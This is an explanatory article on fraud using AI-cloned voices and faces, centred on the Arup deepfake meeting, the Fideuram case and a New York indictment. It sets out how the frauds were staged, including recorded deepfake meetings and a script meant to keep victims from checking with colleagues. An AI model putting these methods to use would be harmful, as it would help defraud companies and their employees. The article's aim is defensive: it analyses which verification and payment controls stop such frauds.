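# AI voice and video cloning in targeted fraud since the Arup case

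## The Arup fraud, step by step

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video meeting with fakes that looked and sounded like colleagues. Arup has about 18,500 employees and worked on the Sydney Opera House and other well-known buildings. The case became the usual example of fraud using cloned voices and faces.

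The fraud builds on older kinds of deception. Spear-phishing is a deceptive message written for one chosen person, using details about that person or their organisation. Phishing by voice call or voice message is called vishing, and phishing by text message is called smishing. Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which someone posing as a manager, colleague or supplier gets an employee to send money. It is usually called CEO fraud when the person impersonated is a senior executive. *BEC fraud in multinational*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, uses the broader term for the Arup case. The term fits, since a supposed chief financial officer asked a subordinate to make secret payments. The new element was the deepfake meeting partway through the fraud. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered by machine learning so that a person seems to say or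 do something they did not.

People disagree about how much that element changes. Some argue that such impersonation is advancing faster than organisations' methods of verifying requests, while others argue that whether a company loses money still depends on ordinary payment controls. The Arup case can support either argument, depending on what happened in and around the meeting, which many retellings describe inaccurately.

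### From the first message to the police report

The fullest official account is in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply that the Secretary for Security, Tang Ping-keung, gave to the Legislative Council on 26 June 2024. Tang did not name the company. A fraudster posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office sent the employee a phishing email inviting them to a group video conference about confidential transactions. During the conference, the employee received instructions to pay. The fraudster then ended the meeting under a pretext and kept sending payment instructions by instant message. The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts.

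The first message arrived in mid-January, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Chen and Magramo, in *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, a CNN report on the police briefing of early February, wrote that the employee at first suspected phishing because the message mentioned a secret transaction. Anti-phishing training tries to produce this reaction. The employee's doubts went away in the meeting, after seeing and hearing people who seemed familiar.

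The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that four to six others appeared to attend the call, including likenesses of finance staff at headquarters whom the employee recognised. Police stressed the number of participants because earlier cases had involved one-to-one calls. Someone who doubts a message from the chief financial officer might well ask a colleague about it, but here the colleagues already seemed to be on the call and to accept the plan.

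The employee then made 15 transfers to the five accounts, Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told the public broadcaster RTHK (2024). The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each. Accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on are usually called mule accounts. Meanwhile, the supposed chief financial officer also contacted other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, which a second report in The Standard described as a way of adding credibility. Posing as someone through several channels at once is called multimodal impersonation. Many people trust a request more when it arrives through a second channel, and this kind of impersonation makes that check less reliable.

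The fraud was discovered when the employee contacted head office. This worked like a callback, a check made by contacting the supposed sender of a request on a number or channel already on file, not one supplied with the request. But the money had already gone. Police received a report on 29 January, according to an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press.

Accounts differ on the timeline. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reported about a week between the first contact and the start of the company's own inquiries. The Standard reported that the transfers took a week and that about another week passed before the employee spoke to headquarters. The longer timeline fits better with a first message in mid-January and a police report on 29 January. If it is right, the recipients had a week or more to move the money before anyone looked for it.

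The police did not name the company. The Financial Times identified it as Arup in May, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, and the firm confirmed this on 17 May. Magramo's CNN report, *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, quotes Arup as saying that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, that its finances and operations had not suffered, and that none of its internal systems had been compromised. Rob Greig, Arup's information chief, later emphasized the last point. By the company's account, the fraudsters persuaded a person with the authority to pay, without breaking into any system. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reports that Arup did not confirm the amount, so the figure of HK$200 million rests on the police account.

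### The meeting was a recording

Many accounts describe a live call in which criminals used deepfakes to appear as executives and talk to the employee. ETC Journal (2025) called it a "real-time deepfake meeting" with several participants. INCIBE's notice also describes the employee interacting with the supposed colleagues. *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning* (Yang, 2024) does too, but it later describes voices recorded in advance.

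The police gave a different account in February 2024, and the government repeated it in June. Chan told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. Tang replied that there was "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". Chan believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos beforehand and added fake voices. RTHK described the source material as genuine past online conferences, and AFP reported that it came from YouTube. According to The Standard, the employee gave a brief self-introduction and had no opportunity to say anything more. This is consistent with a pre-recorded video, since a self-introduction doesn't require a response.

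This evidence is limited because the police stated what they believed after investigating, and neither a copy of the meeting nor a forensic report is public. Their finding also concerns the group conference, and nobody has said whether the one-to-one video calls to other staff were recordings too. But only the police have both investigated the meeting and described it publicly, and the accounts that describe it as live offer no evidence against their finding. "Interacted" appears to be a reporter's ordinary word for attending a video call, which later writers took literally.

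### How cloning works, and what live conversion adds

Voice cloning uses a model to produce speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. In outline, the model has learned from the speech of many people to separate the words from the sound of the voice. From recordings of one speaker, it derives a numerical description of that voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent, then generates new speech to match. The words may come from a script or from another person talking, whose voice the model converts. Chan's description of the Arup audio suggests a script. The South China Morning Post's *Beware sophisticated deepfake scams* quotes Chan as saying the software served to "imitate the voice of their targets reading from a script".

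Face replacement works similarly. A model learns someone's facial features and draws that face onto another person's body, keeping that person's movements and expressions. One photograph found online can be enough, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2025), though more footage from more angles usually improves the result. A simpler method keeps genuine footage of the target and redraws mainly the mouth, so that the lips match a new soundtrack. Yang's account of the Arup meeting, in which software synchronised online videos of the executives with recorded voices, seems to describe this simpler method. But the same article also mentions superimposed faces, and the police have not established which method was used.

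Both techniques can run in advance or live. Someone preparing a clip can spend hours on a minute of video and keep only the most convincing attempt. Live conversion lets the criminal respond to the target, but the software has to transform the operator's face and voice quickly enough for a conversation, with no chance to redo mistakes. It is also easier to disrupt. Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Computer Federation whom Yang interviewed, suggested asking the other person to wave a hand in front of their face, because the movement interferes with the facial data the software is processing.

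Criminals in Hong Kong were using live conversion in the same year. The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) reported that police arrested 27 people in October 2024 over a dating fraud in which swindlers appeared in video calls with the faces of attractive women. The victims lost HK$360 million in total, well above the Arup figure. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) described the calls as real-time deepfakes. Romance fraud requires conversation, often over weeks, unlike a fraud in which a fake chief financial officer only gives instructions.

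So the Arup case is poor evidence that criminals could run a live meeting of several convincing impostors in January 2024. It is better evidence that they didn't need to, because public footage, cloned voices and a script were enough in a meeting where a junior participant would not expect to speak. Such a fraud therefore requires a good deal less than the popular story suggests.

### Which checks would have exposed it

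Because a recording cannot answer questions, the deception would probably have failed if the employee had asked the fake chief financial officer anything and waited for a reply. Most of the tests that the police later recommended would probably have exposed it too. Tang's reply listed asking the person to turn their head and using the content of the conversation to check who they are. By May 2025, the police advice relayed by IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, also included switching to another language and agreeing on a code word beforehand.

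These tests differ in how well they work against a live impostor. Asking the caller to turn their head or wave a hand relies on flaws in the software, which may improve. A code word works however good the picture is, provided the impostor does not know it. Calling back on a number already on file moves the check outside the meeting. These differences would hardly have mattered at Arup, because the fake video was prerecorded and any test that required a response would have exposed it.

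The difficulty was social. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. He said the fraudsters also claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions. A junior employee would need courage to ask a senior executive to wave at the camera in front of half a dozen colleagues, so it makes little sense for a company to rely on that as its defence.

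The payments offered more opportunity to detect the fraud, because instructions kept arriving by instant message after the meeting and the transfers were spread over days. At any point, a callback to the UK office would have revealed that the real chief financial officer had not requested any payments. This check required no knowledge of deepfakes, and it eventually exposed the fraud.

A prompt callback can help recover money even after a payment has been sent. Yang described a case in Xi'an, in mainland China, in which a finance employee sent 1.86 million yuan after a video call with a fake boss, then called the real one to verify. Police and banks froze the transfer and saved 1.56 million yuan, or about 84 percent.

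Another control, dual authorisation, requires a second person to approve a payment independently. Arup has not said whether its Hong Kong office required this for transfers of this size. If it did, the second approver may have relied on the first employee's word, or may have been among the colleagues whom the fraudsters contacted. If it did not, or if the rule applied only above a limit that the transfers did not reach, the missing control explains a good part of the loss. Tang said in his reply only that the employee "gave authorisation", which is compatible with all of these possibilities.

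### The second company, May 2024

On 20 May 2024, three days after Arup's confirmation, an employee at the Hong Kong branch of another multinational with a UK head office received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer. Lo reported in *Hong Kong employee tricked into paying out HK$4 million after video call* that the impostor asked for a video call the next day and told the employee that the money was for a new branch. The call lasted nearly 30 minutes, according to Tang, and the employee sent almost HK$4 million, about a fiftieth of the Arup sum. She discovered the fraud when she checked afterwards. The case was one of three deepfake frauds the police had counted since 2023.

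Tang wrote of one local bank account, while Lo, quoting the police, wrote of several, but their descriptions of the method are compatible. Police believed that the suspect had altered public videos of the executive and played the result during the call. Tang did not repeat for this case the statement that there was no interaction, and half an hour is a long time to hold someone's attention with a recording. Perhaps the clip was long or someone filled the gaps by typing, but the published accounts confirm neither explanation.

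The case still closely resembles the one in January. The employee again received a text message from a purported finance chief based elsewhere, saw familiar features on a video call, transferred the money, and only then sought verification. Lo's report and Tang's reply mention only one executive, so the fraud did not need a group of fake colleagues. Three months of headlines about the first case did not prevent the second, although nobody has reported whether this employee had seen them.

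### What is still unknown

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of an arrest in the Arup case or of any money recovered. The police caused some confusion at the start by announcing six arrests at the briefing where they described the fraud. Those arrests concerned stolen identity cards, which a group had used with deepfakes to apply for loans and open bank accounts. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a written reply to the Legislative Council from December 2024, mentions arrests in the dating fraud but none in the frauds on companies.

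The most promising later news came from the United States, where New York prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men in November 2026. The prosecutors allege a scheme that used deepfakes of executives and lawyers to take in about US$129 million between 2024 and 2026. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) does not name Arup among the victims and treats the Hong Kong fraud as a separate, earlier case.

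There is also no published account of how the fraudsters chose this employee or knew which headquarters staff the employee would recognise. They could have learned this from public webinars and professional profiles, an insider, or an old email leak. Arup said in May 2024 that it could not give details while the investigation continued.

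## The view that cloned voices and faces outrun verification

At Arup, the employee doubted the first message but stopped doubting after a meeting with familiar faces and voices. People who believe that impersonation is outrunning verification expect this to happen often. They argue that most people check a strange request by listening to or looking at whoever seems to have sent it, so a cloned voice can fool even someone who checks, whereas a phishing email relies on the recipient not looking closely. On this view, anti-phishing training helps less than it should, because an employee it has made suspicious may hear the boss's voice on the line and end up more confident than before.

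*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of an employee who follows instructions after recognising the boss's voice, a "trust signal" that cloning can counterfeit. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) conclude from experiments that human perception is "no longer consistently reliable" for detecting clones. They also report that the man who made a fake robocall in President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024 received $150 and used a service with prices starting at $5 a month.

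Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related argument at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He criticised banks that still let customers authorise transfers by voiceprint, and said that AI had defeated the method. He was warning about software that compares voices, which can fail differently from a human listener. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) suggests that a bank's system would probably accept even some clones that people would hear as a stranger. Altman and Farid both have a commercial interest here, since Altman co-founded an identity verification company and Farid co-founded one that develops tools for detecting AI-generated content.

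### Do listeners take a clone for the same person?

A fraudster needs the target to mistake the clone for the person it imitates. Listeners get quite different results when judging whose voice they are hearing than when asked whether it is synthetic.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, using recordings of each speaker's responses to just two prompts. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. About 27 percent of listeners answered "same" for every such pair, while 59 percent did so for every pair of real clips from one speaker.

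Tang and Groh ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures, taken from interviews and podcasts. They made the clones with a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. Their listeners accepted clones less often, but also accepted genuine recordings less often.

| Pair of clips | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (share of all answers) |
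|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two speakers | 11% | 26% |

The lower figures for genuine speech probably reflect differences between the recordings. Tang and Groh paired clips from different interviews, where the room, microphone and speaker's mood all change, while speakers in the earlier study answered prompts through a single web application. People often mistake two genuine recordings of a stranger for two different people, so a clone should be compared with another real recording of the same person, not with a perfect score. On that comparison, clones score 10 percentage points lower in one study and 17 in the other, a modest handicap for a fraudster.

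The clones also varied widely around these averages. Tang and Groh paired 400 clones with their own source speakers, and for about a quarter of these pairs, most listeners thought the two voices belonged to different people. Each pair received only about ten judgments, so some of that variation is chance.

Neither experiment tested the voice of someone the listener knows well, which is the case that matters most for the argument. Barrington and colleagues used the voices of volunteers whom the listeners had no reason to know. Tang and Groh used celebrities, but in 78 percent of trials the listener did not pick the speaker's name from a short list. Earlier research they review found that people who know a voice are better at telling when two different recordings are of the same person. Familiarity could help a fraudster, because someone used to hearing a colleague tired, hoarse or on a bad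 line may forgive small flaws in a clone. It could also hinder the fraud if the listener notices a turn of phrase that the colleague would never use.

Barrington and colleagues cite one large study in which participants told real videos of political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80 percent of the time. The participants were already familiar with most of the speakers. Political speeches also have a characteristic content and rhythm, which gives the audience more clues than a short call about an invoice would.

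Laboratory results may well understate how often a cloned voice would go undetected. Participants in an experiment concentrate on the voice because the experimenter has asked them to, while an employee on a call is thinking about the payment.

### Can listeners tell that a voice is synthetic?

In the second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, a different group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They knew that some clips were fake and had heard examples of both kinds. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on voice identity, wrongly attributes the results of both experiments to the same listeners. Because the groups were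 different, the experiments cannot show that someone who accepts a clone as a particular speaker would also fail to notice that it is artificial.

The original clips averaged about five seconds, much shorter than most fraudulent calls. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips and 83 percent for longer clips that combined reading aloud with a spontaneous answer. The researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions.

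In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices and a clone of each to 50 British listeners and found that the clones could sound as real as the originals. Their method made the comparison harder for listeners because they removed breaths and other noises from both the human recordings and the clones. Breathing was among the cues that participants in the Berkeley study most often said they had used. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, which would suit someone impersonating an executive.

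The largest listening study so far, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), suggests that people have got worse at telling real speech from fake. It compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game with results from a 2021 version. Accuracy on fake clips hardly changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of everything.

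That explanation is incomplete, because listeners who hear as well as before but are more suspicious should catch more fakes, and these listeners did not. Calculated from the published percentages, d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of signal apart, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, where zero is guessing and higher is better. Some of the fall may come from the material, since two of the three collections of genuine speech in the new version did not exist in 2021. The average for fakes also includes many older systems. On clips from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily buy, players were right only 61 percent of the time, almost the same as the Berkeley figure for ElevenLabs clones.

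These players also mistook more than a third of the genuine clips for fakes. Employees who refused every instruction that sounded artificial would therefore turn away many real executives and still obey many impostors.

Only one of these studies used scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), human speakers and AI voices read the same call openings, about supposed bank problems, taxes and prizes. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI 37.5 percent of the time, worse than chance, and often felt fairly confident. The study supports the view only weakly, because it had just 22 listeners and two human speakers, and the AI voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone. The scripts also told the human speakers where to hesitate and say "um", which may have made them sound less natural than they otherwise would have.

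Practice helps only a little, so a company could not expect much from a short session of listening exercises. Players in the online game, who were told the right answer after every clip, improved from 67 percent in their first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen, and then levelled off. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

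Faces appear to be no safer than voices. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people detected deepfakes of all kinds 55.5 percent of the time, and did best with audio, at 62 percent. Results for video vary widely, from barely above chance to 80 percent for political speeches. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers generate fake video for real-time chats with supposed company executives.

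### An early report from 2019

The idea that a cloned voice could deceive an employee predates most of these experiments. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary after a phone call from someone who seemed to be the chief executive of its German parent company. The victim recognised the chief executive's slight accent and the melody of his voice. When the caller asked for a second payment, the victim became suspicious and did not send it.

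This was CEO fraud, though carried out by phone. The evidence that it involved AI is much weaker. It comes from a fraud specialist at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, who believed the criminals had used commercial voice software. Nobody has published a recording or a forensic analysis, and a talented mimic could have produced the same result. The case shows that a familiar-sounding voice could get money out of a company in 2019, but it doesn't establish that the voice was AI-generated.

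### False messages from American officials

Fraudsters can also use a cloned voice to gain a target's trust before asking for anything valuable. On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that, since April, unknown people had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The senders built rapport, then tried to get into the target's personal accounts, for instance by sending a malicious link that they claimed would move the conversation to another messaging platform.

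The warning tells readers to listen closely to tone and word choice, but says in the same sentence that a real voice and a clone "can sound nearly identical", which shows how hard it is to detect a clone by ear. It also recommends finding the person's number independently and calling it, and agreeing on a secret word with family members, neither of which depends on hearing the difference.

Later that month, news broke that someone had been impersonating Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in calls and messages to senators, governors and business executives. A White House official confirmed an investigation, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some recipients heard a voice like hers on the phone. The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators believed it was an AI clone, but the government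 has not published evidence of this.

The impostor deceived some people, at least for a while. Some recipients took the texts for official White House requests, and extracts from the Journal's report in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump’s Chief of Staff* say that some people engaged with the impostor before Wiles alerted her contacts. None of the reports mentions anyone sending money. The voice may have been good enough, but the rest of the impersonation was weak. Lawmakers grew suspicious when the supposed chief of staff asked questions about Trump that she should have been able to answer, and in one case asked for a cash transfer. The messages also contained broken grammar and did not come from her number. Collins and Treene report in *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump’s most powerful advisers* that the White House learned of the scheme because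 sceptical recipients contacted it to check.

The impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio seems to have achieved less. According to a State Department cable of 3 July 2025, an impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the cable as saying that the impostor set up an account on the messaging app Signal in mid-June and left voicemails for at least two of the targets. In this case the department itself attributed the messages to AI. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that an unnamed official told the Associated Press the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". This comes from only one official, from the department concerned, but no other report contradicts it.

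The FBI widened its warning on 19 December 2025. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the activity back to at least 2023 and adds that the impostors also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impostors would discuss a subject the target knew well, or offer a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They then asked for things such as copies of a passport, a wire transfer abroad, an introduction to someone else, or a code that let them copy the target's contact list.

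CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials dates back* reports that the impostors use the contact list to message new targets, posing as the last victim or as someone else those targets would expect to hear from. The two FBI warnings show that criminals persistently use cloned voices in this way, but not how often it works, because neither gives a number of victims or a total loss.

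### Fideuram, February 2026

The strongest case for this view comes from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Fraudsters deceived Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, partly by cloning the voice of someone he knew.

In February 2026 Molesini received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent transfers to secure a financial deal abroad. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the impostor said that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly, so the money had to come from Fideuram. The total was close to €100 million, which was not unusual for such a deal or for a bank that manages about €450 billion.

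Molesini then received a phone call, apparently from the managing partner of the Italian branch of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. He knew the lawyer personally and recognised the voice. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the real lawyer knew nothing about the call. Emails that looked like the law firm's then supplied company names and account details. Molesini instructed the finance director to pay, and about €95 million went abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

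This was multimodal impersonation, as at Arup, but the victim's position made it harder to stop. The Arup employee was taking orders from supposed superiors in a meeting, whereas Molesini chaired the bank and had what looked like confirmation from an outside lawyer. The finance director's instruction really did come from Molesini, who would have confirmed it if called back. Only a callback to Messina or the lawyer would have exposed the fraud.

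Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million, and Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank. About €36 million is still missing, already converted into cryptocurrency. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million, which leaves about €6 million of the total unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovered sum at €59 million, which accounts for the difference.

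Much of this account rests on unnamed sources. Corriere della Sera published the story on 25 September 2026, and il Giornale and Il Post drew on its reporting. Reuters attributed its version to two sources familiar with the matter, while Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The only court action in these reports is a May order by a Milan judge, Sonia Mancini, to freeze the €13 million in Portugal. Such an order secures money during an investigation and does not rule on how the fraud worked. Prosecutors are investigating one foreign national but not Molesini, who resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons.

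No court is reported to have found that the voice was a clone, and no forensic analysis of the call is public. The 2019 evidence had the same gaps. Cloning is a much more plausible explanation now, because it is cheap and a prominent lawyer's voice is easy to find in interviews and conference recordings. The reports do not cover how long the call lasted or how much the caller had to improvise.

Fideuram was one of several Italian targets. In 2025 fraudsters imitated a government minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, most of which the authorities later recovered. According to il Giornale, Milan prosecutors are also investigating two more bank frauds that involved cloned voices. In one, a manager allegedly authorised about €24 million in transfers in May 2026, and in the other a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks have recovered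 part of the money, and prosecutors have so far found no link between the three bank cases.

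## The view that payment controls decide the outcome

A cloned voice cannot move money by itself. Someone in the company has to enter a transfer, often someone else has to release it, and a bank has to carry it out. People who think ordinary payment controls still decide the outcome focus on these steps. They argue that employees comply mainly because of a boss's authority, a demand for secrecy and a short deadline, as they did before AI. They also argue that a control that doesn't require anyone to recognise a voice or a face works as well against a perfect clone as against a poor one.

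The quality of the clone stops mattering during a callback, because the impostor is no longer on the line. It also doesn't matter when a colleague has to release the payment, because that colleague never hears the fake voice and sees only an amount, an account number and some paperwork.

Simple arithmetic also favours this view. The chance of a loss is the chance that the impostor persuades the employee, multiplied by the chance that the controls then fail. If better clones raised the chance of persuasion from one half to certainty, losses would double, but a control that stopped nine out of ten fraudulent payments would cut them to a tenth. These numbers are invented, but the chance of persuasion can never rise above certainty, while a good control can push losses close to zero. The argument is weaker if better clones also make the controls fail more often, for example by convincing an employee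 to skip the callback or talk a colleague into releasing the payment.

### What Arup's information chief said

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, is the best-known person to play down the technology. In the World Economic Forum interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), he called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said it was hardly a cyberattack, because the fraudsters had compromised no systems and affected no data. He thinks people have always deceived each other for gain, and a deepfake only means that someone successfully pretended to be somebody else.

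But Greig holds only part of the view. In the interview he discusses keeping track of who has access to what and rehearsing a response to incidents in general, but not who had to approve Arup's transfers. He also said that people rely heavily on what they see and hear and now have to start questioning it, which is close to the opposing argument. After the fraud he tried making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing, but he was surprised at how much an amateur could do. As Arup's information chief, Greig also has an obvious interest in stressing that the company's systems were not compromised.

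The Arup case does not fit well with the claim that these frauds succeed mainly through authority and secrecy. The first email already used both, and the employee suspected phishing. Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police, quoted in Tech Monitor, said the employee paid because the people in the video conference looked like the real ones. So the fake meeting did help to persuade the employee. But the argument about controls still holds, because a callback would have worked however persuasive the meeting was.

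In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa (2026) argues for controls more directly. Brinsa, who sells companies advice on AI risk, wants someone who was not on the call to confirm the receiving account, using information the callers did not supply.

### Fake chief executives before AI

Fraudsters took large sums by posing as executives and suppliers long before they could buy a cloned voice. JNS's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* describes charges against four recent immigrants from France over frauds that cost five European companies about $10 million. It names Gilbert Chikli as the pioneer of the method. Chikli, a French-Israeli, was then living in Netanya, Israel, and evading the French authorities.

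According to the Israeli prosecutors, the four created fake email accounts and sent employees of large companies forged documents with instructions to pay a new "clearing firm", whose accounts the defendants controlled. In the largest fraud, someone posing as an employee of Chanel persuaded the perfume retailer ICI Paris XL to send almost $6.2 million to a bank account in Bulgaria. In another, an impostor claiming to be a chief executive at Mars got a supermarket chain to divert nearly $365,000 that it owed to Mars.

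These frauds needed even less pressure than the view implies. A customer who owes a supplier money already expects to pay, so the fraudster only has to lie about the account number. If ICI Paris XL had called its usual contact at Chanel about the new account, it would probably have kept its money. The same check would stop this kind of fraud today, even if the request came in a cloned voice.

The older cases can't show how much AI adds, because nobody knows how many such emails failed. JNS says some companies the group approached did not transfer the money. A cloned voice might have persuaded some of them.

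### The New York indictment

A criminal case in New York shows in unusual detail how a fraud with cloned voices allegedly worked. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, alleging that they and others stole about $129 million from companies around the world. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026.

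The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit of using "super intelligence", the department's term for AI. The indictment says "artificial intelligence", according to Brinsa. Authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the United States is seeking their extradition.

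The three men are charged with wire fraud, money laundering, conspiracy to commit both, and aggravated identity theft (McClallen, *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. The Associated Press got no immediate reply from the lawyers representing Soall and Sheetrit, and could not tell whether anyone represented Hazan (Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026).

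Prosecutors say the group usually started with an accounting employee who could approve a large wire transfer. The group emailed the employee in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. It then arranged a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and eventually said where to wire the money.

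According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the group generally used the names of real attorneys, often at one of the world's 50 largest law firms, so an employee who searched for the name would probably find a real lawyer. Calling the firm's main switchboard would have been a much better check, because it would have led to the actual attorney.

The fake lawyer made the fraud harder to doubt, much as the familiar lawyer's voice did at Fideuram. A careful employee wants a second person to confirm the deal, and the group supplied one. But the group may not have needed AI to impersonate the lawyer. The press release refers generally to AI impersonation of both executives and attorneys, but its step-by-step description mentions AI only for the chief executive. Most employees have never heard the outside lawyer speak, so any plausible voice will do.

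Soall, who allegedly played mainly British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, the script was meant to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. In the part Brinsa quotes, the lawyer explains that the company being bought is publicly listed, so confidentiality matters more than usual, and brings up insider trading. The lawyer then says the chief executive had predicted that "you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd", meaning whether any colleague had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The answer is "not yet".

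This is clever because it deals with the employee's question before the employee asks it. Speaking to a colleague would then seem to break both the law and a promise to the boss. The story is believable because real acquisitions involve confidentiality agreements and insider trading rules, and it requires no technology.

The stolen money allegedly went to accounts in at least nine countries, including Spain, Portugal, Singapore and China. Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, reports that the group then converted the money into cryptocurrency and divided it up. Prosecutors link Hazan mainly to this part of the scheme. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that he allegedly boasted of laundering money since 1994. If the prosecutors are right, at least one member of the group had decades of experience in money laundering before the group started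 using cloned voices.

### Two banks and one method

The indictment also describes a failed attempt. On 8 October 2024, an employee at a large New York investment bank received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. According to Brinsa, the message came through an e-signature platform, asked the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer to call. The employee believed the story and authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office, which processes payments after others approve them, stopped it.

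About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same method, prosecutors say. They itemise six losses, including this one, and ABC News lists them all.

| Company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
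| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

ICI Paris XL lost money to a fake email that appeared to come from Chanel. It lost more than any of these companies, except the first, allegedly lost to a group that used cloned voices.

The two bank cases come close to a natural experiment. The same group allegedly used the same method on the same kind of company, a few weeks apart, and asked for similar amounts. In New York the impostors persuaded the employee but got no money. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because it shows that deceiving an employee is not always enough to get the money.

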